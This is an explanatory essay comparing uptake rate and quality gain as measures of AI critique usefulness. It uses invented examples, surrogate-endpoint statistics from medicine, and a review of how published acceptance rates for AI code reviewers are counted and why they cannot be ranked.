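# Uptake Rate and Quality Gain as Measures of Critique Usefulness

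## Critiques, revisers and the two measures

Uptake rate and quality gain are two measures of how useful criticism is to someone revising a piece of work. The uptake rate is the share of comments the person acted on. The quality gain is how much better the revised work is than it would have been if the person had received no comments. Either measure could apply to comments from a teacher or colleague, but the choice between them matters more now that language models write very large numbers of comments on code, essays and reports. The people who build these models need to know whether the comments help. Uptake is easy to record, often with software that is already running. Quality gain is usually what people care about, but it is much harder to measure.

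The critic is the system that comments on a piece of work, and the critique is the set of comments it gives on that piece. The reviser is whoever changes the work after reading the critique, normally a person but sometimes a second model. In *Critique-RL* (2025), for instance, a critic comments on another model's output, and that model then refines it. Uptake means changing the work in line with a comment. Agreeing with a comment without changing the work does not count as uptake.

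### Why people build critics

Much of the interest comes from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise an AI system whose work they cannot easily check alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early study of critics at OpenAI, starts from the observation that it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. If a model points out the flaw, a person may be able to confirm it even if they lacked the skill or patience to look for it. By 2025, the difficulty was partly the volume of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer built because coding systems produce more than people can thoroughly read. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said the goal was to make people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability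 to write it.

A critic need not be more capable than the reviser. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model improves them, provided the criticism does not mislead it. But critics sometimes report problems that do not exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check. Trębacz and colleagues define a comment's value as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. By this measure, a correct comment can have negative value, as in their example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

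### One report, five comments

Take an invented case. A librarian has written a two-page report recommending that a town library open on Sundays. A critic returns five comments:

1. The total in the cost table is too low; the rows add up to more.
2. The paragraph on the survey omits the number of people who answered.
3. A sentence in the conclusion is wordy. (The critic supplies a shorter one.)
4. The cost table leaves out the higher wages that staff earn on Sundays.
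5. The first paragraph gives the wrong year for the library's founding.

The critic is mistaken about the year, so the librarian leaves it unchanged after looking it up. The librarian agrees with comment 4 but has no wage figures to hand, so makes no change. The librarian acts on the other three comments, correcting the total in the table, adding the number of respondents and accepting the shorter sentence.

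The uptake rate is three out of five, or 60%. Uptake measures only whether each comment led to a matching change, so the comment about the wordy sentence counts as much as the one about the wrong total. It doesn't measure how good the report was before or after the revision.

Suppose an experienced reader grades both versions out of 100, without knowing which came first, and gives the draft 60 and the revision 68. The before-and-after change is the revision's score minus the draft's, here eight points. This measures quality, but it includes the effects of everything the librarian did in that hour, such as adding a missing heading that the librarian noticed while rereading and no comment mentioned.

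Neither measure accounts for what the librarian would have done with the same hour and no comments. A careful rereading might have turned up the faulty total and the wordy sentence anyway and brought the report to 65, in which case the critique was worth three points. Or the librarian might have used the time spent looking up the founding year to telephone someone about Sunday wages, and the report might have reached 70. In that case the critique did harm, even though uptake was still 60% and the score still rose eight points.

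### What gets counted as uptake

Many published uptake figures come from software development. A programmer proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request", reviewers attach comments to particular lines, and someone merges the change into the main code. On GitHub, a widely used site for this work, the AI assistant Copilot can be one of the reviewers. Several events on such a site can be counted as acting on a comment.

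The slightest response to a critique is a thumbs-up. GitHub invites programmers to rate Copilot's comments with a thumbs up or down, which requires no change to the code. Trębacz and colleagues report two figures for OpenAI's reviewer: authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. The second figure excludes comments that received no reaction.

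When the reviewer has supplied replacement text, a programmer can also accept it with a click, which puts the text into the code. Counting these clicks misses programmers who agree with the comment but write their own fix, an option that GitHub's *Resolving reviews* also describes. The choice of denominator matters here too. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) defines one rate as the patches that programmers applied divided by all comments calling for action, and another as the same patches divided by the patches that programmers were shown. The second rate is higher whenever some comments never produce a patch good enough to show.

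A comment can also be resolved, meaning that someone marked it as dealt with, whether or not anyone fixed the problem. According to GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request*, the person who opened the pull request can resolve a conversation, and so can anyone with permission to change the code. Since 2021, administrators have been able to block a merge until every conversation is resolved (GitHub, *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations (beta)*), so people may resolve conversations just to merge. In August 2026, GitHub began letting people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026). The choices are "Addressed", "Won't fix" and "Incorrect", which a simple count of resolved threads would combine.

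Separate labels help only if people use them. At the manufacturer Beko, programmers labelled 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments "Resolved", but *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) warns that some programmers may have chosen that label when company policy called for "Closed" or "Won't Fix". Researchers who rely on such labels have to decide what to take them to mean. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) classed a comment as useful if a human resolved its thread or a developer replied with something like "done" or "fixed".

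Cursor uses the same word for something else. The "resolution rate" of its reviewer, Bugbot, relies on a language model, not a click, to decide at merge time whether the author fixed each reported bug in the final code (Kaplan, *Building a better Bugbot*). Kaplan's team checked these verdicts with the programmers concerned and found nearly all of them right. The measure is closer to repair than a button click is, though it confused at least one customer, who asked on Cursor's forum how to mark issues that the team had already fixed (*Bugbot 'issues resolved'*). Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, takes a launch figure of 52% resolved to indicate that the rest were false positives. The rate can't support that conclusion, because a correct comment can also go unresolved, as the librarian's fourth did for lack of wage figures.

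Software can also check whether the commented passage changed afterwards. This needs no cooperation from anyone, but it also counts coincidental changes. To exclude these, *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a test for AI reviewers, counts a comment as addressed only when the later change is a clear, direct response to that particular concern.

The remaining event is a change that fixes the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows that the other events can happen without it. In one example, a function is supposed to reject any quantity that is not positive, and a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment "outdated" but leaves the behaviour unchanged. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, and the one after that is correct. Then a change to a helper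 function elsewhere lets zero back in, without changing the comment's status. Alenezi constructed 441 such cases and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once its lines have changed. The rule wrongly treated the comment as resolved in 460 of the 631 instances where the problem was still there. That rate depends on how many cosmetic edits and relapses Alenezi wrote into the cases, so it doesn't estimate how often the rule fails in real projects, but the kinds of failure are ordinary.

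Nearly every one of these events gives a different figure for the librarian's hour. Suppose the librarian gives comment 4 a thumbs-up, closes all five threads to clear the screen, and corrects the total in the table but forgets that the old total also appears in the summary.

| Event counted | Comments that qualify | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 4 | 20% |
| Suggestion accepted with a click | 3 | 20% |
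| Thread marked resolved | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% |
| Later change to the same passage | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| Change in line with the comment (uptake) | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Problem fully fixed | 2, 3 | 40% |

Comment 4 counts as a changed passage only because it concerns the same table as comment 1. Only comment 3 came with replacement text, so a vendor could truthfully report that the librarian accepted 100% of suggestions. A surrogate is an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Any row of the table could serve as a surrogate for improvement, so an uptake figure means little until its publisher explains which event they counted and what they divided by.

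### Random assignment and the statistics that go with it

A librarian can revise a draft for the first time only once, either with comments or without, so researchers can't observe the difference comments make for one person. They can estimate the average difference across many people by taking several hundred writers with drafts and randomly choosing who receives a critique. The others form a no-feedback control group, whose members may revise for just as long but get no comments. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in skill, diligence and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If the revised reports average 68 in the critique group and 65 in the control group, the estimated effect is three points.

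Some writers will never open their critique, and dropping them from the comparison biases it. Suppose a quarter of the critique group ignored the comments and averaged 62, while those who read them averaged 70. Comparing the readers' 70 with the control group's 65 gives an effect of five points, which may be too high because the control group still includes its careless writers. The readers may be more conscientious and would have averaged 66 without the comments, in which case the comments raised their average by four points.

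The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to receive a critique with everyone assigned not to, whether or not they used it. Here it is 68 minus 65, or three points. The name comes from medicine. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, describe a trial of two kinds of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched from one to the other, some of them because they were getting worse. Regrouping patients by the treatment they ended up with would have mixed the effect of the treatment with the severity of the illness. The method measures the effect of offering a critique, not of reading one. It also requires outcomes from everyone, as *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data* makes explicit, so researchers must decide how to handle the missing outcomes of writers who never hand in a revision.

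A three-point gain on one grader's scale can't be compared directly with a half-grade gain on another's, so researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. If report scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a three-point effect gives d = 3/15 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average writer in the critique group would outscore about 58% of the control group. With a standard deviation of 6, the same three points would give d = 0.5, so a larger d can reflect a more uniform group of writers as well as a better critic.

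Grades and counts of uptake both depend on someone's judgement. Researchers therefore write a coding scheme, a set of rules by which raters or software sort revisions into categories, and check whether two raters who apply it separately reach the same answers. Raw agreement flatters them, since two raters who tossed fair coins would still agree half the time, an illustration from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given by *Measuring agreement among several raters*,

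κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters judge whether revisers acted on each of 100 comments. They agree on 80, and each answers "yes" 60 times. Chance alone would make them agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the comments, so kappa is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

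Cynthia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between two people who sorted 100 code review comments by type. They also compared three language models' labels with the ones those two people had agreed on, and the kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.74. They used the highest-scoring model to sort the remaining comments. A high kappa shows that raters apply the rules in the same way, but the rules can still be wrong for the purpose. For example, two raters could agree every time that the librarian acted on comment 1, even though the summary still contained the old total.

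## Why uptake and improvement can differ

Even if raters could identify every change a comment led to, they wouldn't know how much better the work had become. Writing both measures as formulas shows what each leaves out.

### The two measures as formulas

Suppose a writer has a draft and an hour to revise it. Let Y(1) be the quality of the revision if the writer receives the critique, and let Y(0) be the quality of the revision that the same writer would produce in the same hour without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because either could happen but only one will. The quality gain is the difference between their averages:

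quality gain = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the expected, or average, value over the writers of interest. For the librarian, Y(1) was 68 and Y(0) was 65 in one version of the story and 70 in the other. If D is the quality of the draft, the before-and-after change is E[Y(1)] − E[D]. It exceeds the quality gain by E[Y(0)] − E[D], which is whatever writers would have improved by themselves.

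Quality doesn't enter into the uptake rate at all. To connect the two measures, suppose that each adopted comment has its own effect on the final quality, compared with what the writer would have done without the critique, and that these effects add up. Then

quality gain = comments given × uptake rate × average effect of an adopted comment.

Uptake is one of three factors here, and a critic can raise it while lowering either of the others. The sum is a simplification because, for example, two comments may lead the writer to fix the same fault, and adding their separate effects then counts that repair twice. But it is enough to show how badly wrong ranking critics by uptake can be.

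### Three critics

Suppose three critics each give ten comments on a different report. Critic A's writer adopts eight comments, each of which adds 0.1 points to the report's quality. Critic B's writer adopts three, each worth one point. Critic C's writer adopts six, each worth half a point, but would have made five of those changes anyway. A's and B's writers would have changed nothing without the critiques, and none of the three writers makes any other changes.

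| Critic | Uptake rate | Before-and-after change | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 0.5 |

A ranks first by uptake and B ranks last. The before-and-after change can't distinguish B from C, although B's critique was worth six times as much as C's. C ranks last by quality gain because five of its adopted comments made no difference to the final report.

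### How a high rate can go with a small gain

Critic A's comments are easy to act on but hardly matter. Helm and Hesse (2026), in *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake*, cite a similar pattern in a high-school study by Yu and Xie, where uptake of AI feedback was 86% for surface matters such as grammar and 32% for meaning. At those rates, a critic that divided its comments equally between the two would have an uptake rate of 59%. If nine in ten of its comments were about grammar, the rate would be 81%. Its developers could therefore report a large improvement in uptake by shifting its comments toward grammar, even if the comments were no better.

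A writer can also adopt a good comment and carry it out badly. Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, point out that someone who applies a suggested solution without understanding the problem it was meant to solve may fail for that reason. Suppose a critic tells the librarian to answer the objection that few people would come on a Sunday. The librarian adds a weak answer, which counts as uptake, but the town council now has an objection it hadn't thought of.

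Critic C illustrates the case where writers would have made the changes anyway. This is especially likely with obvious errors. A critic finds them easily and a writer accepts the corrections without argument, but the comments can be redundant because the writer would probably have noticed the errors on a second reading.

Comments can also improve parts of the work they don't mention. After correcting one total, the librarian might check the figures in the other tables. Even a rejected comment can help. If the critic misreads a sentence, the librarian may dismiss the complaint but rewrite the sentence so that nobody else misreads it. The quality gain should include these improvements, as well as losses such as the time the librarian spent checking the founding year, but a count of adopted comments leaves them out.

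Some adopted comments make the work worse. A fourth hypothetical critic makes ten comments, and the writer adopts seven. Six add 0.2 points each. The seventh is to replace "median" with the plainer word "average", which makes a key finding false and lowers the score by two points. The uptake rate is 70% and the quality gain is −0.8. Inexperienced writers may be especially likely to adopt harmful comments. Nelson and Schunn found no statistically significant relationship between student writers' agreement with a comment and whether they acted on it. They suggest that novices may lack the confidence to choose between comments, and so act on everything they understand.

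Finally, a critic can raise its uptake rate by making fewer comments. If critic B left out the seven comments that its writer rejected, its rate would rise from 30% to 100%. The quality gain would still be three points, or slightly more if the writer used the saved time well. That would be an improvement, but no critic knows beforehand exactly which comments a writer will adopt, so a cautious critic would also drop some valuable comments it was unsure of. If B gave only its safest comment, its rate would still be 100%, but its gain would fall to one point.

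### When uptake can stand in for quality

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They may want to know whether a drug prevents deaths, but measure blood pressure because deaths take years to accumulate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for such substitutes, or surrogates. A test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

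Prentice turned this definition into a criterion that researchers can check against data: once they know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. For critics, let Z be the critic to which a writer is randomly assigned, U the writer's uptake and Y the quality of the revision. The criterion is then

P(Y | U, Z) = P(Y | U).

Uptake must also predict quality, or a difference in uptake would not imply a difference in quality. Critics A and B fail the test if the value of each critic's comments is the same for every writer. Three adopted comments from A add 0.3 points to a report, while three from B add three points, so even when uptake is equal, we can predict quality much better if we know which critic the writer had.

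A surrogate that works for one comparison may not work for another. Prentice suggests that some measure of blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, uptake is a poor way to compare a critic of grammar with a critic of arguments. It looks much safer for comparing two versions of one critic that make the same points in different words.

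*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when the criterion holds, a treatment that affects the true outcome must also affect the surrogate. Even then, the criterion doesn't guarantee that an effect on the surrogate means an effect on the outcome. Prentice had to add a separate condition to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out in the outcome. But developers usually want to infer in that direction, from a rise in uptake to a rise in quality.

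Even if writers with higher uptake produce better revisions, the critic with the highest uptake may not lead to the best reports. Diligent writers may act on more comments and produce better reports whichever critic they have. Uptake and quality would then correlate across writers, but the correlation would be no evidence of which critic is better. Similarly, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that proposed surrogates in cancer trials are usually acceptable for individual patients but more rarely for comparing treatments.

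### The surrogate paradox

Even when a new critic raises uptake and uptake improves the work, the new critic can leave the work worse than the old critic did. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

Suppose two versions of a critic make the same one comment on each report, but the new version uses technical shorthand that experienced writers read quickly and novices struggle to follow. Researchers randomly assign 100 novices and 100 experienced writers to each version. Acting on the comment adds ten points to a novice's report, because the novice hadn't seen the problem. It adds only one point to an experienced writer's report, because that writer would have fixed most of the problem anyway.

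| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who act, out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Experienced writers who act, out of 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Uptake rate | 40% | 65% |
| Average quality gain, in points | 3.1 | 2.45 |

Every writer who acts on the comment benefits, and many more writers act on the new version than on the old one. But the additional writers are among those who benefit least, and some of those who benefit most no longer act. Uptake had seemed safe for this kind of comparison, where both versions make the same points in different words.

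Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, trace the paradox to an unmeasured factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Without such a factor, and if the treatment works only through the surrogate, one can predict the treatment's effect on the outcome by multiplying its effect on the surrogate by the surrogate's effect on the outcome. Here uptake rises by 0.25 and acting adds 5.5 points on average, so the calculation would predict a rise in quality of about 1.4 points. Instead, quality falls by 0.65. The unmeasured factor is experience, which affects both who acts and how much they benefit. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it only gives each version the same mix of writers, who still decide for themselves whether to act.

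Yin and colleagues also reproduce an example that Chen's team based on drugs for irregular heartbeats. The figures are invented. The drug raises the chance of a good result on the surrogate by 62 percentage points, and a good result on the surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points, yet the drug lowers the chance of a good outcome by five points. Yin and colleagues also cite a claim that a real drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats caused more than 50,000 deaths.

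*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule the paradox out, which it credits to Parast and colleagues. Applied to critics, they require that writers with higher uptake produce better revisions, that the new critic doesn't reduce the share of writers above any level of uptake, and that at each level of uptake the new critic's revisions are at least as good as the old one's. If all the reports would otherwise have been equally good, the example violates the last condition, because writers who acted on the comment gained an average of 7.75 points with the old version and about 3.8 with the new one. But developers can check that condition only by measuring quality under both critics, which they hoped to avoid by measuring uptake.

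Yin and colleagues offer a test that needs no quality scores for the new treatment. It uses records of both uptake and quality from the old one, plus an estimate of how much the surrogate affects the outcome, and rules out the paradox only if that effect exceeds a minimum. The minimum can be very high. Suppose that with an old critic, 40% of writers acted on its comment, 25% both acted and ended up with a good report, and 40% did neither. If uptake with a new critic is 65%, the test rules out the paradox only when acting on the comment raises the chance of a good report by more than 60 percentage points. Few comments could have so large an effect. The basic version also assumes that critics affect quality only through uptake, so it leaves out improvements that comments prompt elsewhere.

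### The case for measuring uptake

Still, a critique that nobody reads can't help anyone, and Helm and Hesse argue that this is the more pressing problem in schools. They cite a study by Jansen, Horbach and Meyer in which 6,889 of 14,236 pupils (48%) made no changes in response to AI feedback on their writing. Better comments would have done little for those pupils unless something also persuaded them to use the comments. A count of uptake would reveal this problem, which developers would miss if they looked only at the quality of the comments.

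Helm and Hesse blame the way teachers fit feedback into lessons more than the feedback itself, noting that pupils often ignored comments from people too. They propose six phases. Pupils write a draft, receive comments from an AI system and revise alone. They then discuss the comments with a partner or small group, discuss them as a class, and revise again. The proposal is plausible, but their opinion article doesn't test it. A trial would have to separate the effect of the AI's comments from that of the discussions and the second revision, since pupils might improve just as much by discussing their drafts without AI comments.

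Their argument is strongest where uptake is close to zero. It gives much less reason to prefer 80% uptake to 60%, and they worry about one kind of high uptake. If the AI finds every problem and supplies every alternative, they warn, inexperienced writers may work through its suggestions mindlessly and fail to learn how to revise. Measuring quality gain on the current draft would also miss this harm, because it would appear only in later work.

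Uptake also reflects the reviser's judgement. The reviser has read the comment, usually knows what the work is for, and may have information that the critic lacks. The librarian was right to leave the founding year alone, and there is some evidence that revisers act more often on better comments, so uptake is more informative than a count of comments given. But whether a reviser acts on a comment depends on the effort required as well as the comment's merit. The comment about Sunday wages was perhaps the most important of the five, but acting on it would have meant finding the figures.

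Nelson and Schunn describe uptake, which they call implementation, as a likely intermediate step between receiving feedback and writing better. In their model of revision, features of a comment affect whether the writer understands and agrees with it, which affects whether the writer implements it. These features include whether the comment gives a location, proposes a solution or includes an explanation.

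They tested the model on 24 papers from an American history course in which students reviewed each other's work. The reviews contained 1,073 separate points, including praise and summaries, and the researchers compared drafts to see which criticisms the writers had implemented. Writers implemented 58% of the criticisms that proposed a solution and 48% of those that didn't. Understanding the problem made a larger difference. Writers implemented 69% of the criticisms when they understood the problem and 46% when they didn't. They were more likely to understand the problem when the reviewer gave its location and less likely when the reviewer explained it, possibly because student reviewers explained things badly.

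The figures on understanding and implementation rest on only 105 criticisms, because many writers didn't comment on their reviews. The study was also correlational, so it can't show that understanding caused the difference. More importantly here, it measured implementation, not the quality of the revised papers. Nelson and Schunn suggested that comments on a whole paper might improve it more if implemented, but that writers might be more willing to implement comments on a single sentence or paragraph.

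A later study by Patchan and colleagues (2016) of more than 7,500 comments did rate the revisions. Writers were more likely to act on comments that gave a location, but the resulting changes were less likely to improve the paper. Comments on higher-level prose issues showed the opposite pattern. So acting on comments may well improve writing, but how much depends on the comment.

### Training a critic on authors' promises

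These distinctions matter more when developers train a critic on a measure of uptake, because training changes which comments the critic gives. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic of scientific papers on authors' written replies to their reviewers, which come a step before uptake. It used a language model to split the reviews of about 19,000 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, into separate comments and match each with the authors' reply. A comment counted as successful if the paper's authors agreed with it and said they would either revise the paper or leave the matter to future work. Nobody checked whether they then changed anything.

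The team first trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate successful comments. They then trained it further on pairs of critiques, teaching it to prefer the one with more successful comments. Other pairs compared a reviewer's original comments with versions the team had deliberately made worse, for instance by making them vague, inaccurate or trivial. To evaluate the trained critic, they trained another model to predict how authors would respond, and combined its predictions with a filter for comment quality. The predicted success rate rose from 8.0% for the original model to 14.7% for the trained critic. In a separate test, 13 researchers judged comments on their own papers. They considered 58% of the trained critic's comments valid, against 42% for the original model, and said they would act on 40%, against 32%.

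The trained critic also gave fewer comments, averaging 5.7 per paper compared with about 21 for the original model. The researchers drew five comments per paper from each model before calculating success rates, so the shorter critiques didn't automatically raise the rate. But multiplying each model's average number of comments by its average success rate gives roughly 1.7 successful comments per paper for the original model and 0.8 for the trained one. The success rate nearly doubled, while the estimated number of successful comments fell by about half. Authors may still prefer the shorter critique, since they have far fewer poor comments to read and some of the original model's successful comments may have repeated each other. The success rate doesn't show whether their papers would end up better.

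The training most directly rewards comments that authors will concede in public while they are trying to get a paper accepted. It is easier for them to promise a change then than to risk arguing with a reviewer. A comment that they defer to future work counts as a success even though it leaves the current paper unchanged, but a correct comment that identifies a fatal flaw may provoke a rebuttal and count as a failure. Consistent with this worry, after the first stage of training, the critic's gains in successful comments that human reviewers hadn't made were concentrated in requests to test on more datasets. Such requests apply to almost any machine learning paper, and authors can easily agree to them.

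The second stage partly counteracted this by spreading the gains to comments on other matters, including theoretical soundness. After each stage, the critic's comments were also closer than the original model's to the successful comments that several human reviewers had made independently, though less so after the second stage than after the first. This suggests that the critic hadn't simply learned to make safe but trivial remarks. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives of the reply period can shape what authors write, and suggest using evidence from actual revisions in future. That would measure uptake instead of promises, but it would still reward critic C for the five changes that its writer was going to make anyway.

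## Acceptance and resolution counts in AI code review

Most public evidence on uptake comes from code review, because code review sites keep every comment and every later version of the code. These records can be used to check what people did as well as what they promised. Published uptake rates for AI reviewers range from under 1% to over 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each publisher counted.

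### How a bot comments and what the site records

A team usually installs a review bot by adding a short settings file to its project that lists the events that start the bot, such as someone opening a pull request or adding code to it. The bot works out which lines the programmer changed, sends them to a language model with instructions, and posts the model's answer as comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 such tools on GitHub. Six comment on the pull request as a whole, four on each file, and six on particular blocks of changed lines.

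For a comment attached to code, GitHub stores the version under review, the line numbers, the surrounding changes, any replies, and who resolved the thread, if anyone did. Researchers can therefore compare the code the bot saw with the code the team merged. GitHub stores less about general messages, so Sun and colleagues had to infer from the time of posting which version a message was about. None of these records includes the programmer's reason for making a change.

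### Inferring uptake from the later code

Sun and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, to identify comments that contained at least one specific, actionable suggestion. Praise, summaries and vague advice to test thoroughly did not qualify. The team then used another model, o3-mini, to compare the reviewed file with the merged version and classify whether the programmers had carried out all, some or none of the suggestions. If the file hadn't changed, the comment counted as unaddressed. The models separated addressed comments from all others with 91.5% accuracy when tested against human labels for 150 comments on files that had changed.

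The 16 tools had posted 22,326 comments across 178 repositories (shared code projects). For the second analysis, the team kept only English comments that opened a thread in a pull request that was later merged, which reduced the set to 4,486 comments from four tools. They compared these with 1,166 comments by human reviewers in the same projects and periods. Programmers at least partly addressed 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

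The paper's discussion describes these figures as shares of valid comments, but the figures in its results are shares of all comments, including those that failed the first stage. Among valid comments with a definite outcome, the human rate is about 79% and the AI rates range from 1.1% to 25.7%.

The gap is large with either denominator, and the programmers' experience doesn't explain it. Human reviewers mostly commented on newcomers' code, and newcomers were more likely than veterans to act on AI comments. But even among programmers with at most 30 earlier contributions to the project, the rates were 80% for human comments and 16% for AI comments. Some of the gap may reflect authority, because a human reviewer can often withhold approval until the programmer makes a change. The age of the models also matters. All four tools used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models, and programmers addressed 12.6% of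 the valid comments from the GPT-4 family, compared with 5.4% from the GPT-3.5 family.

The method can count a change that the author was going to make anyway, and it can miss a repair in a different file. Simpler rules also miss repairs. In Alenezi's constructed cases, a rule that checked for changes to the commented line missed 41 correct repairs because the programmer had added code around the line without altering it.

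Companies that study their own reviewers report higher rates. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) estimated from later code changes that Google programmers resolved about 40% of the comments from a tool called AutoCommenter. Only about 10% of the tool's comments in the review system drew explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, so ratings alone would have missed most of the programmers' response.

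OpenAI's figure of 52.7% is also based on code changes, but Trębacz and colleagues don't explain who or what decided that a change addressed a comment. Comments led to a change 46% of the time when OpenAI's coding system, Codex, had written the whole pull request, and 53% of the time when a person had. Pull request authors often used Codex to make the changes, which makes it easier to act on a comment. The team also chose to report fewer problems with more confidence, even if that meant missing some bugs, which tends to raise the rate.

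Over 80% of reactions to the tool's comments were positive, but the account doesn't report how many comments received a reaction. If reactions were as rare as feedback was at Google, only about 8% of comments would have received a positive one.

Atlassian reports resolution rates by type of comment for its code reviewer, Rovo Dev. In the company's own projects, code changes resolved between 36% and 43% of the tool's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, and a smaller share of those on design. According to Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), the research behind these figures inferred resolution from later changes near the comment. Their own study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, relied on programmers' written replies.

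### Counting closed threads and replies

Cynthia and colleagues used the status of the thread. They collected 54,791 comments by AI agents in 342 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if GitHub recorded its thread as resolved. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. (The abstract gives 72.9% as Copilot's share of all resolved comments. That share was actually about 85%, because Copilot wrote most of the comments.)

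A thread's status did not always show whether the programmer had acted on the comment. The researchers read 470 discussions in unresolved threads, and in 114 of them the programmer had accepted the suggestion or dealt with the problem without closing the thread. AI agents had also closed more than 1,600 threads. The researchers excluded those threads when they studied which comments people found useful, but the rates above include them.

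The 54.8% for Codex is close to OpenAI's 52.7%, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the first figure counts closed threads in public projects and the second counts code changes inside OpenAI. For Cursor, the two kinds of count differ more. The company's own launch figure, based on whether authors had fixed the reported bugs, was 52%, compared with 67% for closed threads.

Lin and colleagues studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 projects. Of the 332,693 CodeRabbit comments that opened a thread on changed code, they kept the 31,073 that had received a reply from a developer. GPT-5.1 classified 36.4% of the replies as accepting the suggestion, 7.3% as starting a discussion with another person, and 56.3% as rejecting the suggestion. A promise to address the issue in a later pull request counted as acceptance.

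Programmers rejected more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to, but over 90% of comments received no reply, so the overall acceptance rate is unknown. It would be about 3% if programmers had ignored all the comments without replies, and about 94% if they had acted on all of them. Programmers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, since they can just fix the code when they agree. CodeRabbit also learns from their feedback, which gives them a reason to correct its mistakes.

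The sorting rules also favoured rejection, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to label a reply as a rejection by default unless it showed an intention to act or tagged another person. A programmer who asked CodeRabbit to explain a suggestion could therefore be counted as rejecting it. The model's labels agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.74), but the human labellers used the same categories.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

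| Reviewer | What counted | Divided by | Who decided | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GitHub tools (Sun and colleagues) | Suggestion at least partly carried out in the merged file | All English opening comments in merged pull requests | Language models | 0.9–19.2% |
| CodeRabbit (Lin and colleagues) | Reply accepting the suggestion | Comments with a developer's reply | Language model | 36.4% |
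| Rovo Dev (Atlassian) | Later code change near the comment | Comments of one type | Rule based on closeness | 36–43% for three types |
| AutoCommenter (Google) | Later code change resolving the comment | Comments in past code changes | Researchers' estimate | About 40% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Code change addressing the comment | All comments on internal code | Not stated | 52.7% |
| Codex, Cursor, Copilot (Cynthia and colleagues) | Thread closed | All of the agent's comments | Whoever closed it, sometimes an AI agent | 54.8%, 67.2%, 72.9% |

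Copilot's figure in the last column is about twice CodeRabbit's, but this doesn't show that Copilot is twice as useful, because the two figures count different comments. Copilot's includes unanswered comments if someone closed the thread, while CodeRabbit's excludes every comment without a reply. CodeRabbit also made the tool with the 19.2% rate in the first row, so the company has two very different results in the table.

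A common definition would help, but it wouldn't make the rates comparable, because teams differ too. *Automated Code Review In Practice* found that programmers at one company, Beko, labelled 55% of an AI reviewer's comments "Resolved" in one project and 90% in another, even though both projects used the same bot and labelling policy. To rank two reviewers by uptake, researchers would need to assign them at random to similar pull requests and judge every comment by the same rule.

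### Refactoring and functional comments

Rates also depend on the kind of comment a tool makes. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied this at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft. The tool, RevMate, used GPT-4o to suggest comments to human reviewers, who could publish, edit or ignore them. A comment counted as accepted when the reviewer published it. The code's author saw it only afterwards, so acceptance here comes before uptake.

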